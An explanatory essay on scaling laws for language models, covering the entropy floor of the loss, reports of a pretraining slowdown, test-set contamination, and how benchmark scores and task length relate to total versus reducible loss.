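A paper from October 2025, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, has a different explanation for the flattening, which is that most of the loss follows a power law but the rest never did. The argument starts from the rank of the correct token. If the model gave two other tokens a higher probability, the rank error is 2, and if the correct token was the favourite, it is 0. Let $p_e$ be the share of tokens with rank error $e$, and let $Q_e$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave the correct token in those cases. The loss is then $-\sum_e p_e \log Q_e$. Writing $C$ for the sum of all the $Q_e$, and $q_e$ for $Q_e/C$, splits it into three parts:

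$$L = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) - \log C.$$

Error-entropy, $H(p)$, is the entropy of the rank errors. Self-alignment, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, is the divergence between $p$ and $q$. Confidence, $-\log C$, falls as the $Q_e$ values rise.

Suppose the correct token is a model's first choice 80% of the time, with a typical probability of 0.7, and its second choice the other 20%, with a typical probability of 0.2. The loss is 0.61 nats, of which error-entropy accounts for 0.50, confidence for 0.11 and self-alignment for almost nothing.

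The researchers calculated the three parts of the loss for 32 models, spanning five orders of magnitude in size, on text from Wikipedia, C4 and the code-sharing site GitHub. Only error-entropy fell steadily as models grew. It made up nearly 90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones. On this account, the total loss falls more slowly in larger models because the parts that don't improve make up more of it.

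The measured advantage of error-entropy over total loss is mostly small. With all the models pooled, a straight line on log-log axes explained 86% of the variation in error-entropy on Wikipedia and 84% of the variation in total loss. On C4 the figures were 90% and 87%. Within the Pythia and GPT-2 families, total loss on C4 was closer to a straight line than error-entropy was. The only large difference was for GPT-2 models on GitHub code, where the line explained 93% of the variation in error-entropy and 7% of the variation in total loss.

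These comparisons also don't test the standard view, because the fitted lines have no constant term. The standard formula, a power law plus a constant, would bend away from a straight line too. A fairer test would fit that formula to the smaller models and check whether it predicts the larger ones worse than the error-entropy law does.

A deeper problem is that error-entropy also has a floor. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a perfect predictor ranks heads first, with probability 0.6, and tails second, with 0.4. Then $p_e$ and $Q_e$ are identical and $C$ is 1, so the whole loss of 0.67 nats is error-entropy, and none of it is reducible. Error-entropy therefore cannot follow a pure power law forever on text that is partly unpredictable. Because the split doesn't separate reducible from irreducible loss, it can't replace the entropy floor.

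The two parts of the loss other than error-entropy could partly explain a slowdown. Rescaling a model's probabilities without changing their order affects only those two parts. If they are keeping the loss high, a rescaling fitted on separate text might lower it.

### The slowdown that the press reported

In November 2024, Bloomberg (via NDTV) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were seeing diminishing returns from their costly new models. OpenAI's model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes. It had done poorly on coding questions it had not trained on, which two people familiar with the matter blamed partly on a lack of coding data. The same month, Hu and Tong (2024) quoted OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI as current methods hit limitations*.

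Neither story gave a figure for loss. They compared the models' abilities with what the companies had hoped for and spent, and a model can match its predicted loss exactly and still disappoint. Both stories also mentioned a shortage of data, which would flatten the curve well above the entropy of text.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) said that purely scaling pretraining faced enormous costs, dwindling data and diminishing returns. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disagreed in an interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, 2025). He said that GPT-4.5 was where projections from earlier models had put it and that OpenAI was "seeing the same returns". He added that people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o about 60% of the time for everyday use and almost 70% for knowledge work.

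According to the transcript in *GPT 4.5*, the team behind the model attributed its common sense and grasp of nuance to a small further drop in test loss. They also said that OpenAI had mainly been short of compute up to GPT-4, but had become "much more data bound" in some respects with GPT-4.5. They expected to make up for the shortage of data with a series of improvements in data efficiency, of perhaps 10% or 20% each. If there was a slowdown, they thought data was a large part of the reason, and they didn't suggest that the models were running out of things to learn.

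The loss has since fallen faster. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity (another name for log-loss) of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. At those rates, it fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, more than in all the years from GPT-3.5 to February. The obvious conclusion is the title of Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Anthropic has also published measurements of its own models' loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that gains in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity have accompanied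 the improvements in loss.

This is strong evidence that the entropy floor did not cause the slow progress of 2022 to 2025, at least on this code. If the loss could still fall by 0.12, the floor had to be at least 0.12 below the loss of the early 2026 models. The figures plot loss against release date rather than compute, so they don't show what caused the acceleration. More compute, better data and better training methods could all have contributed. The figures also don't show how much reducible loss is left in ordinary prose.

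### When the measured loss is too low

The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model that memorised the test text during training can have a loss below the true entropy. The GPT-4.5 team worried about this, so they liked to test on OpenAI's internal codebase, which they knew wasn't on the public internet.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect by deliberately contaminating training data. They used MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics whose test set has 5,000 problems and about 1.4 million tokens. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set to web text, trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on the mixture, and fitted a scaling law for each number of copies.

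With no copies of the test set in the training data, the fitted floor on the test set was 3.594 nats per token. With one copy, almost all the models had a loss below that floor, although the copy made up only about 0.02% of the largest model's training tokens. With 316 copies, the fitted floor was 0.0347 nats per token.

Getting below the clean floor of 3.594 doesn't prove that a model has beaten the true entropy of mathematical solutions. That floor is an extrapolation from five very small models trained on general web text, so it is probably far too high for mathematical solutions. But the figure of 0.0347 is hard to explain unless the model had already seen the text, because people who write out solutions choose their own wording and order of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the models had memorised the answers. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers,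 the models' scores dropped to almost zero, the same as those of models trained without the test set.

Contamination can also hide a real plateau. If each new generation of models trains on a larger part of the web, its training data may include more copies of an old test set, and loss on that test set would keep falling after loss on new text had stopped falling. Longer training on fresh text can counteract this. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it raised heavily contaminated models' loss on the test set because it diluted the copies.

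No single measurement identifies the entropy floor, so researchers can only rule out other causes of a flat loss curve, mostly by varying one factor at a time and checking whether the loss changes.

| Cause | Observable sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy floor | Nothing else in this table lowers the loss | None, for that text and context |
| Too little fresh text | New text lowers the held-out loss but further passes over the old text do not | New or better text, stronger weight decay, ensembles |
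| Model too small | A larger model does better on the same training text | More parameters |
| Context too short | Loss is still falling towards the end of the context window | A longer context |
| Poor training settings | Another recipe does better with the same text and compute | Retuning at each scale |
| Training text unlike the test text | Loss stalls on the test text but not on text like the training data | Training text of the tested kind |
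| Poorly scaled probabilities | Correct tokens move up the ranking but the loss hardly falls | Rescaled probabilities or a different training objective |
| Test text in the training data, which makes the loss too low | Loss is much higher on new text of the same kind | Private or newly written test text |

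## Do benchmark scores follow the total loss or the loss above the floor?

If the loss flattens because it is nearing the entropy of text, forecasts of benchmark scores from loss depend on whether the scores follow the total loss or the reducible loss, which is the part above that entropy. Scores will flatten if they follow the total loss, but they can keep rising if they follow the reducible loss, because under a power law each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by the same fraction.

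### Finnveden's argument

Finnveden plotted benchmark scores against the logarithm of the total loss. The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues had no floor, so a straight line against the logarithm of the loss was also straight against the logarithm of compute, and extending either line gave the same forecast. With a floor, the two forecasts differ. In an appendix to *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden suspected that scores would keep rising with compute at about their old pace even if the loss began to fall more slowly, and would level off only slowly, at their own limits. The steady relationship would then be between the reducible loss, which is the loss above the floor, and the reducible benchmark error, which is the gap between a model's score and the best attainable score.

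The main text of the essay puts this relationship in mathematical terms. Finnveden expected the remaining error to shrink by the same share with each equal step along a logarithmic axis. If $R$ is the reducible loss and $e$ the reducible error, that means

$$e = k\,R^{m},$$

with $k$ and $m$ depending on the benchmark. Since $R$ falls as $C^{-b}$, the error falls as $C^{-mb}$, which is also a power law in compute. With $m = 1$, halving the reducible loss halves the reducible error, even if the total loss has barely moved.

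The argument needs four things to be true:

- Loss is a good proxy for ability, however a model reached it. Finnveden called this the crucial assumption and expected deviations on single benchmarks to average out.
- Extra compute keeps lowering the reducible loss at a steady rate. A shortage of text could prevent that.
- The relationship between reducible loss and reducible error keeps its shape beyond the models that anyone has measured.
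- A benchmark's limit depends on the benchmark, not on the entropy of ordinary text.

Finnveden presented the conclusion as a suspicion and cited the steady trends that Henighan and colleagues had found for other kinds of data. The GPT-3 results in the essay couldn't test it because the loss curve for those models had not visibly begun to bend.

### Two forecasters on one curve

A made-up benchmark shows how much the choice matters. Compute-optimal models score 27% on it when trained with $10^{21}$ FLOP and 73% when trained with $10^{24}$. On the logit scale, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ for a score $s$, these are −1 and +1. The logit has no upper limit, so forecasters can extend a straight line on it without predicting a score above 100%.

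Two forecasters each draw a straight line through the two points and extend it to $10^{27}$ FLOP. One plots the logit against the logarithm of the reducible loss, and the other plots it against the logarithm of the total loss. Both calculate their losses from the original Chinchilla fit with unrounded coefficients.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Total loss (nats per token) | Reducible loss | Score, reducible-loss line | Score, total-loss line |
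|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 2.295 | 0.602 | 27% | 27% |
| $3.2\times10^{22}$ | 2.046 | 0.353 | 50% | 55% |
| $10^{24}$ | 1.900 | 0.207 | 73% | 73% |
| $10^{25}$ | 1.838 | 0.145 | 84% | 79% |
| $10^{27}$ | 1.764 | 0.071 | 95% | 86% |
| Unlimited | 1.693 | 0 | 100% | 90% |

The first and second thousandfold increases in compute each cut the reducible loss by 66%. These cuts are equal steps on a logarithmic axis, so a forecaster who uses the reducible loss predicts that the second increase will raise the logit by another 2, to 3, which is a score of 95%. The total loss falls by 17% in the first step but only 7% in the second, which makes the second step 39% as long on a logarithmic axis. A forecaster who uses the total loss therefore predicts that the logit will rise by only 0.78, to 1.78, which is a score of 86%. This forecaster can never predict a score above about 90%, because the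 total loss can't go below 1.693.

That 90% is the value of the fitted line at the loss floor, not a property of the benchmark. On a harder benchmark with logits of −3 and −1, the same method would give a limit of 55%, even if every question had a clear answer. A model at the floor would assign every continuation its true probability, and it is hard to see why such a model would get almost half of those questions wrong. This supports Finnveden's view, but a perfect predictor of human writing would also predict human mistakes. On a question that most writers get wrong, it would give the wrong answer the highest probability.

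The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues has a higher floor, which makes the two forecasts differ slightly more. At $10^{27}$ FLOP, the total-loss line then gives 84%, and it never goes above 87%. The reducible-loss line still gives 95% because, under any power law, multiplying compute by a given factor always lowers the logarithm of the reducible loss by the same amount.

That stability disappears if the forecaster has to convert a measured loss into a score. Suppose the losses in the table are correct but the forecaster subtracts the wrong floor. The measured loss at $10^{27}$ FLOP translates into a score of 92% with a floor of 1.60 nats and 99% with a floor of 1.75. The floor is uncertain by at least 0.15 nats, so a forecaster who believes Finnveden may do better to plot the scores directly against compute.

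One more model could distinguish the two lines, even if its loss isn't near the floor. In the row for $3.2\times10^{22}$ FLOP, which lies between the two known points, the total-loss line is 5 percentage points higher than the other line. A score near 50% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of that size could be detected. This test would work only if real scores followed one of the two lines exactly, and nobody has a strong reason to expect that.

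### Formulas that hide the difference

Total and reducible loss differ only by a constant, so shifting a curve of scores against one gives the curve against the other. Saying that scores follow the total loss therefore conflicts with saying that they follow the reducible loss only if both claims specify the curve's shape, such as a straight line on a logarithmic axis. For some common shapes, the claims don't conflict even then.

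Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, used one of these. They modelled the average error on a set of benchmarks as

$$\text{Err}(L) = \varepsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L},$$

where $\varepsilon$, $k$ and $\gamma$ come from the fit. Since perplexity is $e^{L}$, this is a power law in perplexity. Now split the loss into a floor and a reducible part, $L = E + R$:

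$$\text{Err} = \varepsilon - \left(k\,e^{-\gamma E}\right)e^{-\gamma R}.$$

Subtracting a floor from the loss first changes only the constant in front of the exponential, so the fit and the forecasts are the same whatever the floor's value.

Gadre and colleagues point out that the formula sets a limit. At the floor, the error is $\varepsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma E}$. Just above the floor, $1 - e^{-\gamma R}$ is approximately $\gamma R$, so the error above that limit is approximately proportional to the reducible loss. This is Finnveden's power law with $m = 1$. Like the power law, an exponential fit therefore predicts that scores keep improving as long as the reducible loss shrinks. The two may predict different final scores, because nothing in the exponential fit makes its limit equal to the best attainable score.

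To test the formula, Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They chose 17 benchmark tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 points. They fitted the curve to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and used it to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Training that model took about 20 times as much compute as training all six together.

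For models trained on the RedPajama collection, the predicted average was off by 0.05% of its value, compared with 0.14% for C4 and 2.94% for RefinedWeb. Single tasks were far less predictable. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82% of its value, depending on the training text.

The 0.05% error was also partly luck. Leaving the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit raised it to 10.64%. The method therefore needed a model fairly close to the target, whereas good predictions of the loss took about a tenth as much compute. The target used less than $6\times10^{21}$ FLOP, where about a fifth of the loss would still be reducible on the original Chinchilla curve. No model in the experiment was close enough to a floor to show what happens there.

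### Floors fitted to the answers themselves

Forecasters can also measure the loss on the benchmark's own answers instead of on general text. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this for eight multiple-choice benchmarks in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large models.

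Their prediction has two steps. The first fits the Chinchilla formula to the task loss, which is the loss on the correct answer given the question, in bits per byte. Each benchmark gets its own floor. The second turns task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b.$$

The curve depends only on the difference between the loss and the midpoint $L_0$. If a forecaster subtracts a floor from the loss, the fit will lower $L_0$ by the same amount. So fitting this formula can't show whether scores follow total or reducible loss either.

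Bhagia and colleagues predicted the larger model's scores to within 4.2 percentage points on average, and the smaller model's to within 3.8. On MMLU the errors were 0.3 and 0.6 points, but on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions, they were 8 to 11 points. The published coefficients also imply a maximum accuracy for each benchmark, which the curve gives when the task loss reaches its fitted floor.

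| Benchmark | Fitted floor (bits per byte) | Implied highest accuracy | Predicted, 13B model | Measured, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.45 | 77% | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| HellaSwag | 0.50 | 97% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| PIQA | 0.72 | 89% | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| Social IQa | 0.95 | 64% | 59.9% | 61.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.00 | 93% | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.20 | 51% | 44.9% | 48.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.65 | 68% | 52.7% | 63.8% |
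| ARC-Easy | 0.56 | 79% | 77.2% | 87.2% |

On ARC-Easy, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8 points higher than the formula's maximum for a model of any size. Both steps contributed to the error. The model's task loss was about 0.51, below the formula's floor of 0.56. The curve that converts loss to accuracy was also too low, predicting only about 82% even from the measured loss.

A limit of this kind comes from extrapolating twice, and results from small models constrain neither step well. The 51% for OpenBookQA and the 64% for Social IQa are therefore not reliable bounds on what language models can do.

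Task loss, the loss on the answers, wasn't clearly a better predictor than loss on general text. When Bhagia and colleagues used loss on C4 instead, the relative error on the two ARC benchmarks fell from 9–18% to 1–4%. Averaged over all eight benchmarks, the error with C4 loss was 3.0% for the smaller target model and 5.4% for the larger, compared with 5.9% and 6.1% with task loss. They preferred task loss because it better predicted MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most.

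They also tried putting the Chinchilla formula inside the S-shaped curve and fitting all the parameters at once. The floor and the midpoint then merge into a single constant, so the scores alone determine where the curve levels off. That version did worse on half the benchmarks and failed to fit CommonsenseQA.

### Forecasting from compute alone

Researchers at Apple left out the loss entirely. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to training compute:

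$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $Q$ is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tasks so that 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score. The formula gives an S-shaped curve with only two fitted numbers and no floor. Krajewski and colleagues argue that a formula for loss needs a floor because text has entropy, whereas a model with unlimited compute could in theory reach 100% accuracy.

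This is very close to what Finnveden proposed. If the reducible loss is $R = aC^{-b}$, one can replace compute with reducible loss and get

$$-\ln Q = A\left(\frac{R}{a}\right)^{\alpha/b}.$$

When accuracy is high, $-\ln Q$ nearly equals the error $1 - Q$, so the formula becomes a power law between error and reducible loss. Applied to the two scores in the made-up example, it gives 93% at $10^{27}$ FLOP, much closer to the reducible-loss forecaster's 95% than to the other forecaster's 86%.

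The evidence comes from 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. The researchers fitted scores on 12 benchmarks using runs between $3\times10^{18}$ and $6\times10^{21}$ FLOP, then predicted scores for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science quiz, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The broken power law of Caballero and colleagues, which has more fitted parameters, had an average error of 2.5 points.

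In a direct comparison, forecasts that went through the loss did worse:

| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Power law from compute to accuracy | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Broken power law from compute to accuracy | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Compute to loss, then a straight line to accuracy | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Compute to loss, then an S-shaped curve to accuracy | 4.7 | 6.4% |

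Krajewski and colleagues blame compounding errors in the two-step method, where an error in the predicted loss grows when the second step converts that loss into accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues had found that two steps worked better than one, but their one-step formula had seven parameters and only 16 models to fit them to. Their larger target also used about 200 times more compute than the largest model in the ladder, compared with at most 6.7 times in Apple's test. The two results are compatible if the one-step formula's success depends on having few parameters and many runs to fit them to.

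Apple's comparison supports forecasting scores without the loss, but it doesn't test whether scores follow total or reducible loss. The two-step methods modeled scores as a straight line or an S-shaped curve in the loss, and the fitted constants in both adjust for any floor that is subtracted. The extrapolation was also short, reaching only 6.7 times the compute of the last known point. At that distance, the two forecasters in the made-up example differ by only about 4 points, which is less than the direct method's error on its worst benchmark. A clear answer would need a longer extrapolation.

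Compute is also a useful predictor only while the training text stays the same. Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4 alone, at 44 levels of compute. General question-answering scores followed the formula as before, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, so a forecast based on compute alone would have been badly wrong for those subjects.

The formulas compare as follows:

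| Formula | Effect of subtracting a floor from the loss | Score when the loss reaches its floor |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line or S-curve in the logarithm of loss, as in Finnveden's charts | Changes the shape of the curve | Wherever the fitted curve happens to be |
| Exponential in loss (Gadre and colleagues) | Changes only the constant $k$ | Wherever the fitted curve happens to be |
| S-curve in loss (Bhagia and colleagues) | Changes only the midpoint | Wherever the fitted curve happens to be |
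| Power law between reducible error and reducible loss (Finnveden's suspicion) | Essential to the formula | The best attainable score |
| Power law from compute to $-\ln$ accuracy (Krajewski and colleagues) | None, since the formula contains no loss | 100%, or a ceiling fitted separately |

The only direct test of Finnveden's suspicion is to compare the logarithm of total loss with the logarithm of reducible loss, and none of these studies did that. The comparison would require models whose loss is close enough to the floor that the two logarithms change at very different rates, and a better estimate of the floor than anyone has.

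### Does it matter how a model reached its loss?

Finnveden's proxy assumption is easier to test. Qin and colleagues had models trained on fresh text seen once, on repeated text, and on a mixture of text and machine-written paraphrases of it. If benchmark results depended on how a model reached a given loss, the three groups should form separate curves when those results are plotted against loss.

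Qin and colleagues averaged accuracy over five benchmarks, including HellaSwag and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. When they plotted this average against the loss on held-out text, runs of every kind and size fell along a single curve. Small models score close to chance on harder benchmarks such as GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, so for those they measured the loss on the correct answers instead, and the results also formed a single curve. They conclude that held-out loss predicts ability regardless of how a model was trained.

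This is good evidence that repeating or paraphrasing text doesn't change the benchmark score that goes with a given loss, at least for averages over several tasks. It is weaker evidence for the proxy assumption in general, because all the models had the same design, had at most 600 million parameters, and were trained on the same collection of text. Models trained on different collections can have the same loss but different scores.

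Scores that fall on a single curve when plotted against total loss also do so when plotted against reducible loss, so the result doesn't favour either view. At least a third of the loss was still reducible even in the largest models, according to the researchers' fit, and the logarithm of the total loss was still falling at a reasonable rate in all the runs.

### The benchmark's own ceiling

The highest achievable score on most benchmarks is somewhat below 100% because some answer keys are wrong and some questions are ambiguous. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, for example, 30 might have wrong keys and another 40 might have two equally good answers, only one of which the key accepts. A perfect solver would get the other 930 right and about half of the 40, for a score of 95%. A model that scores 94% could then gain only one more point.

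The ceiling is rarely known, so forecasters guess or fit it. Finnveden assumed that the best attainable score was about 5% above the human score where one was available, and called the 55% maximum for translation a somewhat arbitrary guess. Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial data point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to each fit. Krajewski and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100% in their main analysis but also proposed a version of their formula with a lower ceiling.

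A ceiling can easily be mistaken for the effect of an entropy floor. Suppose the made-up benchmark has a ceiling of 90% and the reducible-loss forecaster knows this. The forecaster divides both scores by 0.9, extends the line on the logit scale as before, and multiplies the result by 0.9. The forecast for $10^{27}$ FLOP drops from 95% to 88%, only two points above the forecast from total loss. If a real model then scored 87%, nobody could tell from that number whether the score had followed the total loss or the reducible loss with a 90% ceiling.

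Experts can help separate the two explanations by reviewing the questions that the best models miss. If they find that the answer keys are right and the wording is clear, the ceiling is not holding the scores down. This review costs less than training a larger model.

Ambiguous questions also make rankings near the ceiling less reliable. Majumdar considers a benchmark where each question has several legitimate answers and the key contains one of them, drawn at random. If the organisers drew a new key and scored the same models again, the new scores would not correlate perfectly with the old ones. Small differences between leading models on such a benchmark may therefore reflect which answers happened to be in the key.

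### Tasks that scale cannot perfect

Wrong keys are a fault in the benchmark. Majumdar makes a stronger argument, that many tasks have a ceiling of their own, which no amount of scale can raise. Let $X$ be the input a model receives and $Y$ the desired output. The reliability ceiling is

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $I(X;Y)$, the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output. The ceiling is 1 if the input settles the output completely and 0 if it is no help at all.

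The proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a message can't add information about something outside it. A model's answer depends only on its input and on random choices unrelated to the right answer, so it can't contain more information about the right answer than the input does, no matter how many parameters the model has or how much text it trained on.

Majumdar's reliability ceiling, $R^*$, is a share of information, though, not a limit on accuracy, so a low ceiling can coexist with a fairly high benchmark score. Suppose that, given everything in the input, the right answer is "yes" 90% of the time for half of a set of yes-or-no questions and "no" 90% of the time for the other half. Each answer has 1 bit of entropy without the input and 0.47 bits with it, so $R^*$ is 0.53. A model that always gives the likelier answer will still be right 90% of the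 time.

A task's ceiling can fall below 1 for two reasons. The input may lack information that someone could supply, such as a user's preferences, a document or a medical test result. Or the missing information may have no fixed value, because the best answer depends on the reader's taste. In Majumdar's classification, formal proofs and fully specified programs can reach a ceiling of 1 from the input alone. Factual questions and diagnoses can reach it once the model has the missing facts, for example through a search tool. Creative writing and open-ended advice can't reach it.

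Programming shows why the entropy of text need not limit a benchmark score. Programs that meet the same specification can differ in variable names, layout and algorithm, so the loss on code has a floor above zero. But any program that works passes the test suite, so the maximum score is still 1, as Majumdar notes. A model can be as uncertain as a perfect predictor about which correct program a person would write and still write a correct one every time. For tasks of this kind, Majumdar's theory supports Finnveden's assumption that a benchmark's limit is separate from that of ordinary text.

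The disagreement concerns tasks where uncertainty about the text is also uncertainty about what counts as a good answer. Majumdar argues that this uncertainty compounds in long outputs. Suppose each token has at least a probability $\epsilon$ of making the output unacceptable, even if all the tokens before it were fine. Then the chance that an output of $n$ tokens is acceptable is at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$. If $\epsilon = 0.001$, a 1,000-token output has at most a 37% chance of being acceptable.

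How much this limits larger models depends on whether $\epsilon$ can fall. Part of $\epsilon$ comes from the model's own errors, which better training can reduce. The size of $\epsilon$ also depends on how much variation the scoring tolerates. If a paraphrase counts as correct, most of the unpredictable word choices don't count as errors, and $\epsilon$ can be tiny even when the entropy of the text is large.

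Majumdar looks for signs of these ceilings in published results, using a saturation index that is high when the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark are close together. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had top scores close to perfect. All but one of the writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum. One would expect this pattern if writing had a lower ceiling.

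The leading models' scores could also cluster because the models are similar. Developers use much the same methods and text, so their models may cluster at 70% on a writing benchmark because none is yet good enough to score 80%. A stronger test would be to track the top scores on the same benchmarks over several generations of models and check whether they stop rising as the reducible loss falls.

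## Why might a small fall in loss bring a large gain in ability?

Under the original Chinchilla fit, raising compute tenfold from $10^{24}$ FLOP lowers the total loss by only about 3%, but the reducible loss by 30%. Arora and Goyal argue that the drop in reducible loss matters more, because that part of the loss reflects the model's mistakes. But the reducible loss is still an average over every token in a text, and an answer can depend on just one token.

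### One token in a thousand

Suppose that one token in every thousand decides whether an answer is right. It might be a minus sign in a calculation or the word "not" in a legal summary. A better model raises the probability of the correct token in those places from 0.1 to 0.9 and is otherwise no different. Its average loss falls by

$$\frac{1}{1000}\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 0.0022 \text{ nats per token},$$

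which is about 0.1% of the total loss at $10^{24}$ FLOP. But on a 1,000-token answer with one such token, the model now succeeds nine times in ten instead of one time in ten.

Ten times more compute at that point lowers the loss by 0.06 nats, which is equivalent to making the same improvement on 28 tokens in every thousand. Even at $10^{27}$ FLOP, the next tenfold increase would be equivalent to making it on about ten tokens per thousand. These figures show that a small fall in loss could come from a large improvement on a few tokens, but not that real models improve in this way.

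In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on each token of a fixed validation set during more than 110 training runs. The models had 290 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. A typical token's loss stayed high for a while, dropped over a short stretch of training, and then levelled off. The same token's loss dropped at about the same point in runs with different random seeds, so the timing was not mainly due to chance.

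They described each token's loss after $t$ steps of training with an S-shaped curve:

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{after}} + \Delta_i\left[1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)}}\right].$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the time of the drop, $\lambda_i$ is how sharp it is and $\Delta_i$ is its size. The drops had similar shapes but happened at very different times. Wang and colleagues used one typical shape and the distribution of times to closely reproduce the rate at which the overall loss fell. The same method worked when they varied the amount of data or model size instead of training time.

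This is good evidence that a smooth loss curve can consist of many sudden local improvements, but it doesn't show that the tokens involved decide whether an answer is right.

A low average loss can also hide an error that makes the whole answer wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a transformer that has to copy a string of zeros and ones exactly. Suppose the model can copy some endless string, cut off at any length, with complete confidence. Then there are other strings that it copies wrongly, even though its loss on them approaches zero as they get longer. The proof uses an earlier result that a slight change to a very long input hardly affects a transformer's predictions. A model that reliably copies a thousand zeros will therefore tend to write a thousand zeros even when the last digit should be a one.

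If a model copying a 1,000-digit string gives each of the first 999 correct digits a probability of 0.9999 and the last only 0.001, its copy is wrong even though its average loss is a near-perfect 0.007 nats. Correcting the last digit would make the whole copy right but lower the average loss by less than 0.007 nats. Veličković and colleagues saw the same trend, with some noise, when they asked a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to copy long strings.

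### Errors over long tasks

Majumdar used the way errors accumulate to argue that long outputs have a low ceiling. The same arithmetic means that a small gain in reliability can greatly extend what a model can do. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and any error ruins the task. It completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. Setting this equal to a success rate $s$ gives the longest task it can do at that rate:

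$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Chance of getting one step right | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 |

Raising per-step accuracy $p$ from 99% to 99.9% would look like a small improvement on a benchmark of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer, because that length is inversely proportional to the error rate when $p$ is close to 1.

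How task length relates to loss depends on how quickly the error rate falls. If it falls in proportion to the reducible loss, each tenfold increase in compute makes the tasks a model can complete about 1.4 times longer, however close the loss is to its floor. That growth has no limit, but it requires rapidly increasing compute. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, notes that the compute needed to reach a loss $L$ grows as $(L-E)^{-1/b}$, where $b$ is the exponent for compute. With the original Chinchilla exponents, halving the reducible loss, and so doubling the task length, takes about 88 times as much compute. Lu argues that progress continues because better hardware and algorithms keep making that compute cheaper.

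The growth also stops if training cannot remove some errors. If a model fails on 1% of steps and half of those failures come from ambiguous instructions, training can lower the failure rate only to 0.5%, which limits the model to tasks of about 138 steps at a 50% success rate.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested models on a long task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

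They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest did the first step almost perfectly, but larger models kept the total right for many more turns. Even the best, the largest Qwen3 model, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

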